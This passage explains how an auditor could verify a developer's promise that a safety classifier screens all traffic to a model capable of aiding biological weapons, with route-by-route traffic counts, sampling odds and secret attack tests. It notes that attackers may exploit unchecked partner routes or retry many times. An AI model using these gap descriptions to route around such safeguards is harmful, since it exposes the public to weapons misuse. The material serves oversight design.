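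### Checking one commitment

Developers commonly promise not to release a dangerous model until adequate safeguards are in place. "Adequate" is too vague, so suppose a developer makes the promise specific. Its model has reached the company's threshold for help with biological weapons, and the main safeguard is a classifier that checks requests and answers.

| | What the developer and auditor would need |
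|---|---|
| Claim | Before any outsider can use the model, the classifier checks all traffic and stops at least 95 per cent of attacks in a hidden test |
| Evidence | A list of every way to reach the model, traffic records from each, and the test results |
| Who checks | Internal auditors confirm the list; outside auditors examine the records and run the test |
| When | Before release, after any change to the classifier, whenever a new partner gets access, and automatically every day |
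| After a failure before release | The launch waits until the auditors have repeated the failed check |
| After a failure following release | The company closes the affected route within a day, informs its board, auditor and regulator, searches past traffic for misuse, and publishes an account within 30 days |

The list of routes matters most, because people may reach the model through the company's app, other firms' software, or a cloud provider. For each route, the auditor compares the number of requests the model answered with the number the classifier checked. If the model answered 50 million requests in a week and the classifier checked 49.5 million, half a million went unchecked. Once this comparison is set up, it can run automatically every day at almost no expense.

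The auditor should also trace some individual requests, in case the totals are wrong. If a share *g* of traffic goes unchecked, the chance that a random sample of *n* requests misses the gap entirely is

(1 − g)^n

If 1 per cent of traffic is unprotected, an auditor who samples 300 requests has about a 5 per cent chance of missing the gap. For a gap of 0.1 per cent, the chance rises to about 74 per cent. A small partner could easily account for so little traffic, and a patient attacker would look for such a partner. If the auditor sampled 300 requests from each route separately, they could not miss a route with no protection at all.

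The claim includes a success rate because full coverage is not enough if the classifier is easy to fool. The auditor has to keep the test attacks secret, or the developer could train the classifier to recognise them. The 95 per cent figure is still a judgment. An attacker who can try a hundred times may need only one success, so the auditor should also check whether the developer notices and blocks people who keep trying.

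The consequences in the table would have to come from the developer's framework or its contract with the auditor, because SB 53 provides only for a fine and does not let the state halt a release. If the commitment appeared in the framework the law requires, breaking it could bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation. If it appeared only in a voluntary policy, the state probably could not act unless the developer had also made a false statement about it.
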